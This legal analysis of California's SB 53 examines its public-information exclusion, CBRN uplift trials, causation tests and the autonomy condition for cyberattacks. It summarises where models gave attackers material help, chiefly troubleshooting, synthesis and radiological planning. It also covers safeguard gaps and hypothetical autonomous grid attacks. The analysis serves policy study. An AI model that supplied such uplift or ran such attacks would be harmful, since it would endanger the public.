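Freedom of speech also supports the broad reading. The First Amendment protects most publication of lawful information, including facts that a criminal could use, though it is unsettled how far that protection extends to a model's answers. SB 53 doesn't ban any answer, but it does require companies to write and publish documents about risk, and the First Amendment also limits laws that compel speech. Those duties would be easier to challenge as unconstitutional if they arose because a model repeated what was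 in library books, and the exclusion reduces that danger. A person who collects scattered public facts into a clear handbook has the same constitutional protection as the people who first published them, so if the exclusion exists to protect speech, it should arguably cover synthesis too.

### The case for a narrow reading

A would-be attacker with ten thousand papers may not know which ten matter, which of those contain mistakes, or what to do when a step fails. A model can help with all of this by selecting the relevant information, putting it together and discussing it with the attacker, which is help the papers don't provide. The committee's pathogen example describes this kind of help.

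The Act's wording also supports a narrow reading of the exclusion. The first pathway refers to "expert-level assistance", while the exclusion refers to "information". A chemistry tutor provides both, but most of the tutor's value is in the assistance. On this reading, the exclusion covers the risk that comes from the facts but not from the tutoring.

The narrow reading also affects ordinary educational answers less than its opponents suggest. An answer about how nerve agents work does not create a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, and it is not expert-level help in making a weapon, so it falls outside the main definition even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters only when a risk is otherwise serious enough to count as catastrophic, and it seems reasonable to ask the developer to assess such a risk. The duty is only to assess and disclose, which also weakens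 the free-speech objection.

The exclusion still covers some cases under the narrow reading. If a complete weapon manual is already online and a model recites it, the recital could be expert-level help, but the exclusion applies because the public already has the information in a similar form. The same should hold for a translation or a plain summary. For output that goes further, the narrow reading is the better one, though it can be hard to distinguish a good summary from a synthesis.

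### What export controls suggest about synthesis

The export rules appear to favor the broad reading. In the 2011 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security considered electronic services that charge high prices for the value they add by "retrieving and organizing information in a useful way". The information remained free of controls if it was also in a public library or otherwise published, however useful the service. In a related answer about patents, the agency explained that it is impossible to deny access to such information because anyone can get it from the public record and pass it on.

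But the export rules don't contain SB 53's requirement about form. According to the eCFR, they treat information as published after unlimited distribution "in any form". The agency's answer about organizing information therefore doesn't carry over to SB 53. Its practical reason doesn't either, because anyone can get the ten papers in the earlier example but not the finished synthesis.

The export rules also make an exception to their general approach when the form of the information affects how dangerous it is. Since 2020, they have controlled certain files for making firearms even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. A published drawing of the same part would normally be exempt. The ready-to-use file leaves less work for the person who downloads it, just as a tested set of instructions leaves less work than a stack of papers.

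Advice is another hard case. Under the 2011 guidance, a professor with expertise in tiny electronic devices would "quite possibly" need a license to advise a foreign manufacturer, because applying personal knowledge abroad is itself an export. The 2016 answers exempted a university's catalog course on designing fast chips, but usually not a company's proprietary course on machine tools. These examples only partly support the narrow reading, since the need for a license still depends on whether the advice includes controlled technology.

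A separate set of rules for military equipment goes further. The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* lists "the furnishing of assistance (including training)" to foreigners separately from the furnishing of technical data. The eCFR's *Part 125* confirms that public-domain information is outside the controls, but under section 124.1, Americans need approval to provide such assistance even if all the information they rely on is in the public domain. These rules expressly treat expert help as more than the facts behind it, whereas in SB 53 the point depends on one word, "form".

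### AI-written text on ordinary websites

SB 53's last condition rules out other foundation models as sources, but not specialized AI. The committee described a drug-design system that researchers modified in 2022 to design toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. A tool trained only for chemistry is probably not a foundation model, which must be trained on broad data and have general uses. If someone published the system's list of agents, the exclusion could apply to a frontier model's output that repeated it.

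The exclusion is harder to apply when a person asks a foundation model for a weapon protocol and posts the answer on a public website. On a literal reading of the exclusion, the source is now the website, which is not a foundation model. The exclusion would then cover the same protocol if another company's model, or the model that wrote it, gave it to someone else. Anyone could bring a model's output within the exclusion by posting it online, and the exclusion would cover more information as AI-written text spread across the web.

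If a protocol is online only because a model produced it, it arguably isn't "otherwise" publicly accessible, since the public can't get it except from a model. A court could also read "source" to mean where the information originated, not where someone finds it. Either reading would preserve the purpose of the condition, but both would be hard to apply because readers often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a page. There is also a practical argument for the literal reading, since people can find a protocol on an open website with a search engine, whoever wrote it. A developer that wanted to be safe under any of these readings could rely only on sources published before foundation models were able to write them.

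## How much help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons stays covered?

SB 53 covers the risk that a model will help someone make or release a CBRN weapon only if the help is "expert-level" and the risk doesn't come from information already public. Current models often give expert-level help, so coverage depends mostly on the public-information exclusion. The best evidence on how much models add to public information comes from uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model.

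### What counts as expert-level

SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level assistance". The phrase could mean help as good as a specialist might give, or only help that lets a beginner do what a specialist can do. The first reading fits the words better, because "expert-level" describes the assistance and not the person who receives it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to measure quality. The researchers, mainly from Amazon, defined expert-level instruction as what a teacher with a relevant PhD and experience explaining complex subjects to non-experts would give. Specialists rated attack plans that people with little scientific training had written with a pre-release model. Plans at the level of a PhD student or teaching assistant counted only as "near expert". Even so, 69% of the chemical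 plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological reached expert level or better. The researchers' cutoff was 10%. SB 53 has no cutoff, so a model that gives expert-level help only occasionally might still qualify.

Written tests suggest the same about biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert biologist.

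The help must also be "in the creation or release" of a weapon. Those words clearly cover making a harmful agent and dispersing it, but an attacker also has to obtain materials, move them and avoid the police. Obtaining materials is arguably part of creating a weapon. Even expert advice on escaping afterwards probably isn't help with creation or release.

### What an uplift trial measures

In a typical trial, one group has a model and the internet, and the control group has only the internet. The researchers block chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group, so it has roughly the sources that count under the exclusion, which are public sources other than foundation models. If the group with the model does much better, the model probably gave people something they could not easily get from those sources.

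However, a trial measures whether people succeed at a task, while the exclusion depends on the information and its form. Suppose a model takes a minute to find an obscure public manual that the control group never finds. The trial shows uplift, but the exclusion applies because the model only repeated a public document. A trial can also show no uplift when the exclusion doesn't apply, because the model gave correct advice that isn't public anywhere and the participants were too clumsy to use it.

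Trial results also depend on who takes part, so a null result among beginners doesn't show that a model wouldn't help a skilled team. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of practical skill still holds them back. Organized groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The exclusion depends on whether information is public, regardless of who asks for it.

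### Trials up to 2025

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an MIT classroom exercise as evidence on biological weapons. The exercise had no control group, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so it couldn't show whether the students would have found the same information with a search engine.

The first controlled trials found little uplift. Gupta and colleagues list three from 2024:

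- The RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a model and the internet and others with the internet only. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly.
- OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people, half of them experts and half students. It found mild uplift at most, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.
- Anthropic ran a trial with 30 people and found no significant uplift.

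These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND, for example, tested models from the summer of 2023.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues give the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These gains are large, but in groups this small, one or two unusually good or bad plans can greatly change the average. The trial also tested only planning. When Anthropic tested eight people in a laboratory the same year, it found no evidence of uplift.

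### A study on screens and a trial in a laboratory

Two larger studies, both published in February 2026, seem to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% when novices could also use several leading models. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracy rate itself was about 3.4 times as high. Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of problems, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four.

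The only set on which models didn't help, a virology design task, is the most relevant to SB 53. The researchers gave every participant the key published paper. The control group averaged 58% and the group with models 53%, no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, part of what models contributed elsewhere was finding the right public source. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

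The other study took place in a working laboratory. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), this was because nobody knew whether a model like OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, could help a beginner do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

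Few people in either group finished the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect.

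The group with models did slightly better on other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

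The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. The screen study is better evidence that models provide expert knowledge, while the laboratory trial better measures how much that knowledge helps a beginner. A developer could not use the laboratory result to claim the exclusion, because poor results in the laboratory don't make a model's advice public. The result is more relevant to whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

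### Troubleshooting and tacit knowledge

Scientists learn many skills by watching and practicing, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This tacit knowledge is hard to write down. Published papers also tend to describe the procedure that worked and leave out failed attempts, so a reader whose experiment fails may not learn why from the paper.

Some tacit knowledge is public, however. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgment. A developer could cite public videos of a technique to claim the exclusion for a model's written description of it. It is debatable whether a video and a written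 description are "substantially similar" in form.

Troubleshooting is harder to exclude because the answer depends on what one person did wrong. It may also explain much of the uplift. Zhang and colleagues found that access to models increased major error correction by 37 percentage points, while independent research and explanation hardly changed. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 6 to 67 points, and it relies on classifications made by an AI system. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, so people may not notice how much it helps them.

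Models also introduce errors. In the laboratory trial, they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognize a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question. Participants with access to models found them less helpful by week eight than in week two.

### A fact, a plan and a correction

Suppose a man with some chemistry training wants to make a chemical weapon and asks a frontier model for help on three occasions. Coverage of that help depends on whether a court compares the model's answers with public sources fact by fact (the broad reading of the exclusion) or as a whole (the narrow reading).

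| What the model gives him | Is it expert-level help? | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about a chemical's effects, found in any toxicology textbook | Probably not | Excluded | Excluded |
| A complete plan drawn from 20 public papers and adapted to his budget | Yes | Excluded if every step is public | Covered |
| A diagnosis of why his first attempt failed, and how to correct it | Yes | Excluded only if the advice is public | Covered |

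The correction may stay covered even on the broad reading. A laboratory handbook might list common mistakes, but no handbook identifies which one this man made. A developer would have to argue that the relevant information is only the general advice, and that matching it to his case adds nothing. That argument is weak if he had already read the handbook and still couldn't find his mistake.

A real conversation would mix all of this help together. The exclusion removes the risk "from" public information, so one textbook fact doesn't exclude everything else the model told him. The developer would have to consider how much risk remained without the public information, and SB 53 provides no method for dividing the risk.

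### When the gain is small

Suppose 2% of people who try to make a particular weapon would succeed using public sources, and 3% would succeed if they also used an AI model. The model raises the success rate by one percentage point, or 50% in relative terms. SB 53 doesn't specify which figure matters, so a company that wanted to sound reassuring could cite the first and a critic could cite the second.

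The risk also depends on how many people try. A model that raises each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point adds one expected success if 100 people try, but only one per thousand years if one person tries every ten years. Even a small probability may be material when a success could kill thousands, but the developer needs an estimate of how many people will try, which no uplift trial provides.

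The public-information exclusion might remove some or all of the extra percentage point. The whole gain could come from excluded information if the model only helped people find public instructions faster, but it would probably stay covered if the model corrected their mistakes. Researchers can't tell which happened from the 2% and 3% results alone, so they would also need to study the conversations.

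A trial would probably miss a gain of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 3% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. The laboratory trial had fewer than 80 in each. A trial could therefore find "no significant uplift" even if the model made success 50% more likely.

A relative gain in the laboratory also doesn't translate into the same gain in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment about a hypothetical result, but it shows that informed people expect barriers beyond laboratory skill.

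### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most trials have been about biology, but Gupta and colleagues studied all four kinds of weapon, with 527 participants. One group planned an attack with a search engine, another with the model, and a third planned without the model, then revised the plan with it the next day. The researchers counted uplift as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new plans and revisions.

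| Weapon | Plans with the model rated expert-level | Material uplift over public tools | Historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | Attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 plots |
| Biological | 19% | No | Attackers used an agent in 23 of 89 plots |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Attackers used an agent in 3 of 42 plots |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | Authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or transfers |

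More than two-thirds of the chemical plans were expert-level, but the model did not make them materially better than plans written with public tools. One explanation is that the public sources were already good, in which case the exclusion might cover much of the model's help. Another is that neither group's plans would have worked. This is possible because specialists gave the chemical plans written with the model only about an 11% chance of delivering the weapon.

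Reflection AI concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge is at the level of "general, publicly available science", which sounds like a claim that the exclusion applies. Its main reported evidence is a score of 62% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. The test's designers left out information they considered too sensitive to publish. Such a test can show that a model knows some chemistry, but not that everything it might tell an attacker is public.

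For radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, the model did produce material uplift. Amazon added training examples and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the researchers retested it. The initial uplift is evidence that information can matter even when an attack depends on a scarce material. But the participants only wrote plans, and a real attacker would still need to obtain a radioactive source.

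The trial may also have missed part of what SB 53 covers. Its scenarios involved attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The worst radiological attack in the historical data caused 50 casualties, which would fall one short. But a radiological attack might exceed the property threshold while seriously injuring few people, because contamination could make buildings unusable. The researchers rated only the chance of mass casualties, not the cost of contamination.

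Nuclear weapons depend most on materials. The researchers asked participants to plan how to obtain weapons-grade material and smuggle it across a border, not how to design a bomb. Specialists gave the plans written with the model an 8% chance of delivering the material. The public-information exclusion probably matters less for nuclear weapons, since governments classify many of the important details. The main definition matters more, because a developer could argue that a model's help creates no material risk when its user can't get weapons-grade material. That argument would be weaker if the user already had some or the model gave useful help with stealing it.

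### What developers compare their models with

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", a level of chemical and biological capability it calls CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic had also judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

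SB 53 does not separate known weapons from new ones in this way. Expert-level help with a known weapon fits the first pathway, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk at CB-1. But the exclusion is more likely to apply at CB-1, because scientists have written about known weapons for decades. No public source can contain a complete plan for a weapon nobody has invented, although on the broad reading a developer could point to public sources for the individual methods.

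Testing has moved away from the comparison closest to the exclusion, which is between a beginner with a model and a beginner using public sources. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic already accepts that several of its models can significantly help people with basic training. Anthropic's assessments therefore focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. That is a sensible use of testing effort, but it produces less evidence on the beginner comparison.

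Safeguards don't remove the need to assess what a model can do, because a large frontier developer's framework must cover both. Safeguards can also be much broader than the law requires. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, presumably including many that a school textbook could answer. Narrower safeguards can fail. In the screen study, 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

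Some developers compare their models with baselines that include other AI models, which SB 53 doesn't allow for the exclusion. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's safety framework compares a model with "textbooks, internet, existing AI". Reflection AI compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, in a trial of 20 people without scientific training. Participants had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, relying only on the model they were given. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounted for most of the gap.

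Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores give that some support, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift over public sources. Beam is probably below SB 53's computing threshold. A standard estimate puts its initial training at about 3 × 10^24 operations, though later training added more. If a developer above the threshold ran the same trial and found that its model helped novices no more than Kimi K3 did, that would not show that the public-information exclusion applies, because Kimi K3 is also a foundation model.

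## How much must a model contribute to a harm?

SB 53 prevents a developer from treating another AI model as a public source of information, but the developer can still argue that other software, or another person, was responsible for a harm. That argument depends on whether the developer's model materially contributed to the harm. The Act requires a material contribution in its main definition of catastrophic risk and mentions it again in the other-software exclusion, but never defines the term. New York and Illinois copied both passages, as did the July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised.

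California's existing law on causation suggests that a model's contribution is material if it is more than trivial, even if other software or a criminal contributed far more. The answer is less clear when the harm would have occurred without the model.

### What the repetition adds

In the main definition, the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion refers instead to the model's own contribution. Courts avoid reading any part of a statute as redundant, so this difference may matter.

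For example, a company might sell a security product that combines a frontier model with a network scanner. A fault in the scanner shuts down a dam's controls and floods a town, while the model is only writing reports. The company's deployment of the model arguably contributed to the flood, because customers got the scanner along with it, but the model itself did not. The exclusion depends on the model's own contribution, not the whole product's.

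Even here, the exclusion may be unnecessary. A catastrophic risk must involve a frontier model doing one of the three things in the pathways, and writing reports isn't one of them. It is hard to think of a case that meets the main definition but falls under this exclusion. Lawmakers sometimes repeat a limit to reassure the people it protects.

The exclusion helps show what "materially" means. It covers harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute" to that harm. A model can therefore be part of the cause without contributing materially, so "materially" must exclude at least some real contributions.

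The Act's whistleblower rules are another clue to how much a model must contribute. In AGORA's copy of the Act, an employee who sues over retaliation has to prove only a "contributing factor", a weaker phrase than the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the word "materially". The company can then defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway, and the definition has no similar provision. But California's older retaliation law has similar wording, so lawmakers may have copied it without comparing it to the definition.

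### Is another AI model "other software"?

SB 53 doesn't define "other software" either. SB 1047's exclusion covered "other software, including other models", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). SB 53 omits "including other models", so someone could argue that lawmakers no longer wanted the exclusion to cover combinations of AI models.

The remaining words suggest the opposite, because "other software" implies that the frontier model is software, and a second AI model would then be software too. The answer matters little, because a developer whose model played no real part in a harm could still rely on the main definition.

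A similar question is whether an agent's tools count as other software. An agent works through programs such as web browsers, and through scaffolding, the code that passes the model's instructions to those programs and returns the results. In ordinary English, these tools are software. SB 1047 listed giving a model "access to tools or data" separately from combining it with other software, which might suggest a distinction. But the items on that list overlapped, and SB 53 has no such list.

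If so, almost every agent is a frontier model in combination with other software. The exclusion could therefore be relevant whenever an agent does harm, but it will seldom apply, because the model usually decides what the tools do. For example, if a program sends ten thousand malicious commands that a model chose, the model still contributed materially to the damage.

The exclusion doesn't mention people or hardware. So if a model's help was trivial next to a skilled chemist's work, the risk falls outside the Act only if it doesn't meet the main definition.

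New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). SB 53 has no express requirement of that kind, so a developer that tests its model alone could miss a risk that SB 53 covers.

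### Tests from California tort law

Tort law, which determines when someone must pay for harm to another person, has several tests for causation. The simplest is the but-for test, under which something causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

California courts prefer a different wording because of the state Supreme Court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old boy who couldn't swim drowned on a trip to a lake with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence had not caused his death. The trial judge had given the jury a but-for test under the name "proximate cause", and the Supreme Court thought the name had probably misled the jurors, because it suggests the nearest cause. It told trial courts to instruct juries to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

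The Judicial Council of California's current instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that, in a reasonable person's view, helped to bring about the harm. A "remote or trivial" contribution is not enough. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. With that sentence, the test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test.

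The but-for and substantial-factor tests give different answers when two independent causes operate at the same time and either would have been enough to cause the harm. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, neither fire is a but-for cause, since the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Judges leave the optional but-for sentence out of the jury instruction in such cases, so each fire can be a substantial factor.

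California courts have set a low standard for what counts as a "substantial" contribution to a harm. *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) concerned a shipyard worker who had inhaled asbestos from many companies' products and died of lung cancer. The jury assigned 1.2% of the fault to Owens-Illinois. The Supreme Court of California said that a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical". The Judicial Council's notes also quote a later case in which "a very minor force that does cause harm" was enough.

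The court in Rutherford also allowed asbestos plaintiffs to prove causation by showing that a product contributed substantially to the risk of cancer, because nobody can tell which fiber started a cancer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) states this rule as a standard jury instruction.

None of these tests binds a court interpreting SB 53, which is a disclosure law, and lawmakers could have written "substantial factor" if they had wanted that test. Still, the Act's phrase "materially contribute" is close to it. In Mitchell, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier case that described a cause as "a material element and a substantial factor". The Act's instruction to construe it liberally and its use of the word "contribute" also support a low standard. RAISE originally covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled",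 and enabling something usually means making it possible, whereas a person can contribute to a result that would have been possible without them.

### One attack, six versions

Suppose someone builds a system from a frontier model, a smaller open-weight model and ordinary tools. Once started, it runs without human supervision and cuts off a region's electricity, and 80 people die. The tests give different results depending on what the frontier model did and whether anything could have replaced it.

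| The frontier model's part | But-for cause? | Substantial factor? | Did it add risk beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds the only way into the grid, and no other model could have | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It finds the way in, but the attacker had an equally good model ready to use instead | No | Disputed | Depends on whether the attacker would have switched |
| It and the open model break in separately, and either break-in would have been enough | No | Yes | Yes, as a backup |
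| It, the open model and an automated script each disable one substation, and losing any two would have been enough | No | Yes | Yes, as a spare |
| It corrects one line of the open model's code, without which the attack would have failed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| It translates the ransom note | No | No | No |

The substation case shows why the but-for test works badly for systems with many parts. Without any one of the frontier model, the open model or the script, two substations would still fail and the blackout would still happen, so under that test none of the three caused it. The Judicial Council's notes cite a tobacco case that avoids this result. The court there said that causes can each be sufficient even if it takes some combination of them to produce the harm.

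The corrected line of code raises the opposite problem, because the model was necessary but did very little. A developer would say that one line out of thousands is not material. In Mitchell, the Supreme Court of California warned that defendants had begun to use the word "substantial" as an extra barrier when their conduct was plainly a but-for cause. If a court took the same view of "materially", the correction would count. The word would still rule out the ransom note, which resembles the court's own example of an insignificant contribution, a lighted match thrown into a forest fire.

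### When another model could have done the same

The case of the attacker's unused model matters most in practice, because competing developers often have models of similar ability. A developer could rely on the optional sentence in the jury instruction, since the same harm would have occurred without its model. The exception for simultaneous causes doesn't obviously defeat this argument, because the spare model never ran. The marginal-risk principle also supports the developer, because another model adds little danger if a would-be attacker can already download an equally good one.

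There are good reasons to reject this defense. If it worked, two developers with equally capable models could each cite the other's, and neither would have to plan for a danger that both models create. Lawmakers prevented that outcome in the public-information exclusion by ruling out other foundation models as sources, and it would be strange if a developer could make the same comparison when arguing causation. The defense is also hard to prove, because a different model would probably have attacked at another time or by another route, perhaps with different victims, so the harm might not have been the same.

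The death threshold is also hard to apply when a model makes a harm worse. Suppose an attack would have killed 60 people without the frontier model and kills 80 with it. A developer could argue that the model contributed to only 20 deaths, not to the death of "more than 50 people". The opposing argument, that the model contributed to one incident that killed 80, is closer to the Act's wording. If the attack would have killed only 20 people without the model, both arguments put the harm over the threshold, because the model added 60 deaths.

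### From past injuries to future risks

Courts developed these tests for injuries that had already happened, where a court can examine the victim and the defendant's conduct and hear evidence about other possible causes. A developer writing a risk assessment has no attack to examine and doesn't know who the attacker will be or what other software they will use.

The standard of proof is also hard to carry over. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, and a "mere possibility" is not enough. If that rule applied to the chance of a disaster, almost nothing would qualify as a catastrophic risk, because almost no release makes a mass-casualty attack more likely than not.

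Suppose an AI-run attack on the electricity grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a particular model has an 80% chance of contributing materially if it does. The more-likely-than-not rule could sensibly apply to the 80%. But the chance of the attack itself only has to be "foreseeable and material", and one in a thousand might well meet that standard when many lives are at stake.

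Contribution to risk suits a forecast better than the other tests, and it still works when either of two causes would be enough to produce the harm. Suppose the frontier model and the open model each have an independent 60% chance of breaking into the grid. The chance that at least one would succeed is 84%, so the frontier model adds 24 percentage points to the risk from the open model alone. If both succeed, neither is a but-for cause of the blackout, but releasing the frontier model still increased the risk.

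If the attacker could have used another model, the frontier model's contribution depends on how likely the attacker was to switch. By the same arithmetic, the frontier model added nothing if the attacker would certainly have switched. If there was only an even chance of a switch, the attack would have had a 30% chance of success without the frontier model, so the frontier model added 30 percentage points. A developer seldom knows enough about attackers to choose between these figures.

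*Rutherford* is an imperfect precedent for this approach. Its rule was for proving what had caused an existing disease, and everyone accepted that asbestos causes lung cancer. In *Molina*, a later case, the parties disputed whether a chemical could cause a particular cancer, and the defendants successfully opposed using the asbestos instruction, according to the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Lenient asbestos causation standard rejected in toxic tort case*. A developer could similarly argue that the uplift trials haven't settled whether models help beginners make biological weapons. But SB 53 is expressly about risk, so a court could consider risk without borrowing a special rule from asbestos cases.

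The older tests are more useful after an incident, because a developer deciding whether to report it can investigate an actual event. But the developer may have records from its own model and none from the other software involved, which makes it hard to tell whether the model was necessary for the harm or only one of several sufficient causes.

### When a person misuses the model

A developer might also argue that a criminal who misuses a model is the real cause of the harm. In negligence cases, someone else's crime sometimes relieves a defendant of responsibility, especially if nobody could have foreseen it. But the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) tells jurors that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm remains responsible even if someone else's conduct was also a substantial factor.

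The argument is even weaker under SB 53. The first pathway covers help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, which normally means helping a person who intends to use it. If that person's decision always broke the causal link, the pathway would cover almost nothing. The main definition also includes the developer's "storage" of a model, which would rarely contribute to mass casualties unless someone stole the model and misused it. In the Act's findings, the Legislature expressed concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions.

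Companies that build products on a model are in a similar position. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available to others for modification or "combination with other software", so lawmakers expected other companies to change models and connect them to new tools. But a risk might still be unforeseeable if it results from a change that nobody could have anticipated.

New York originally gave developers much more protection. Under the June 2025 version of RAISE, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as a result of the developer's activities only if:

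- those activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them; and
- better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The second condition could have excluded most terrorism. A developer might foresee that someone will eventually misuse a model to make a weapon without thinking it probable, and SB 53 requires only a foreseeable and material risk. Courts sometimes read "probable consequence" loosely, so the two standards might have differed less in practice. The third condition could have perversely excluded harm from misuse that no reasonable safeguard could stop, however dangerous the model was.

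The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the clause. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, Gluck calls the result a "broad standard" in both states.

The clause's removal is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought of it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Governor Kathy Hochul's proposed amendments as a complete rewrite of the bill, largely to match California's wording. The final amendments repealed the whole earlier text, including the clause. The rewrite broadened the law's coverage of misuse by humans, though it weakened the law in other ways.

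One related provision survived in New York's law. Under it, nothing in the law prevents a large developer from "asserting that another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The provision doesn't make that argument any stronger. SB 53 has no equivalent, but a developer in California could make the same argument without one.

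## Which AI cyberattacks count?

SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a possible source of catastrophic risk only if a frontier model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition, part of the second pathway, leaves out more cyber risk than the three exclusions combined. Spies and criminals usually direct their own attacks, and the Act doesn't require a developer to plan for a model that helps them, even if the result is a long blackout or the theft of billions of dollars.

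### How the condition came to cover cyberattacks

The July 2025 version of the bill listed four "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". According to that month's summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this item did not require the model to act autonomously. The phrase "limited human intervention" applied only to a separate item on extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies. Lawmakers later merged the two items and applied a stricter version of the phrase to both. SB 1047 had also covered some assistance with cyberattacks, where a model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

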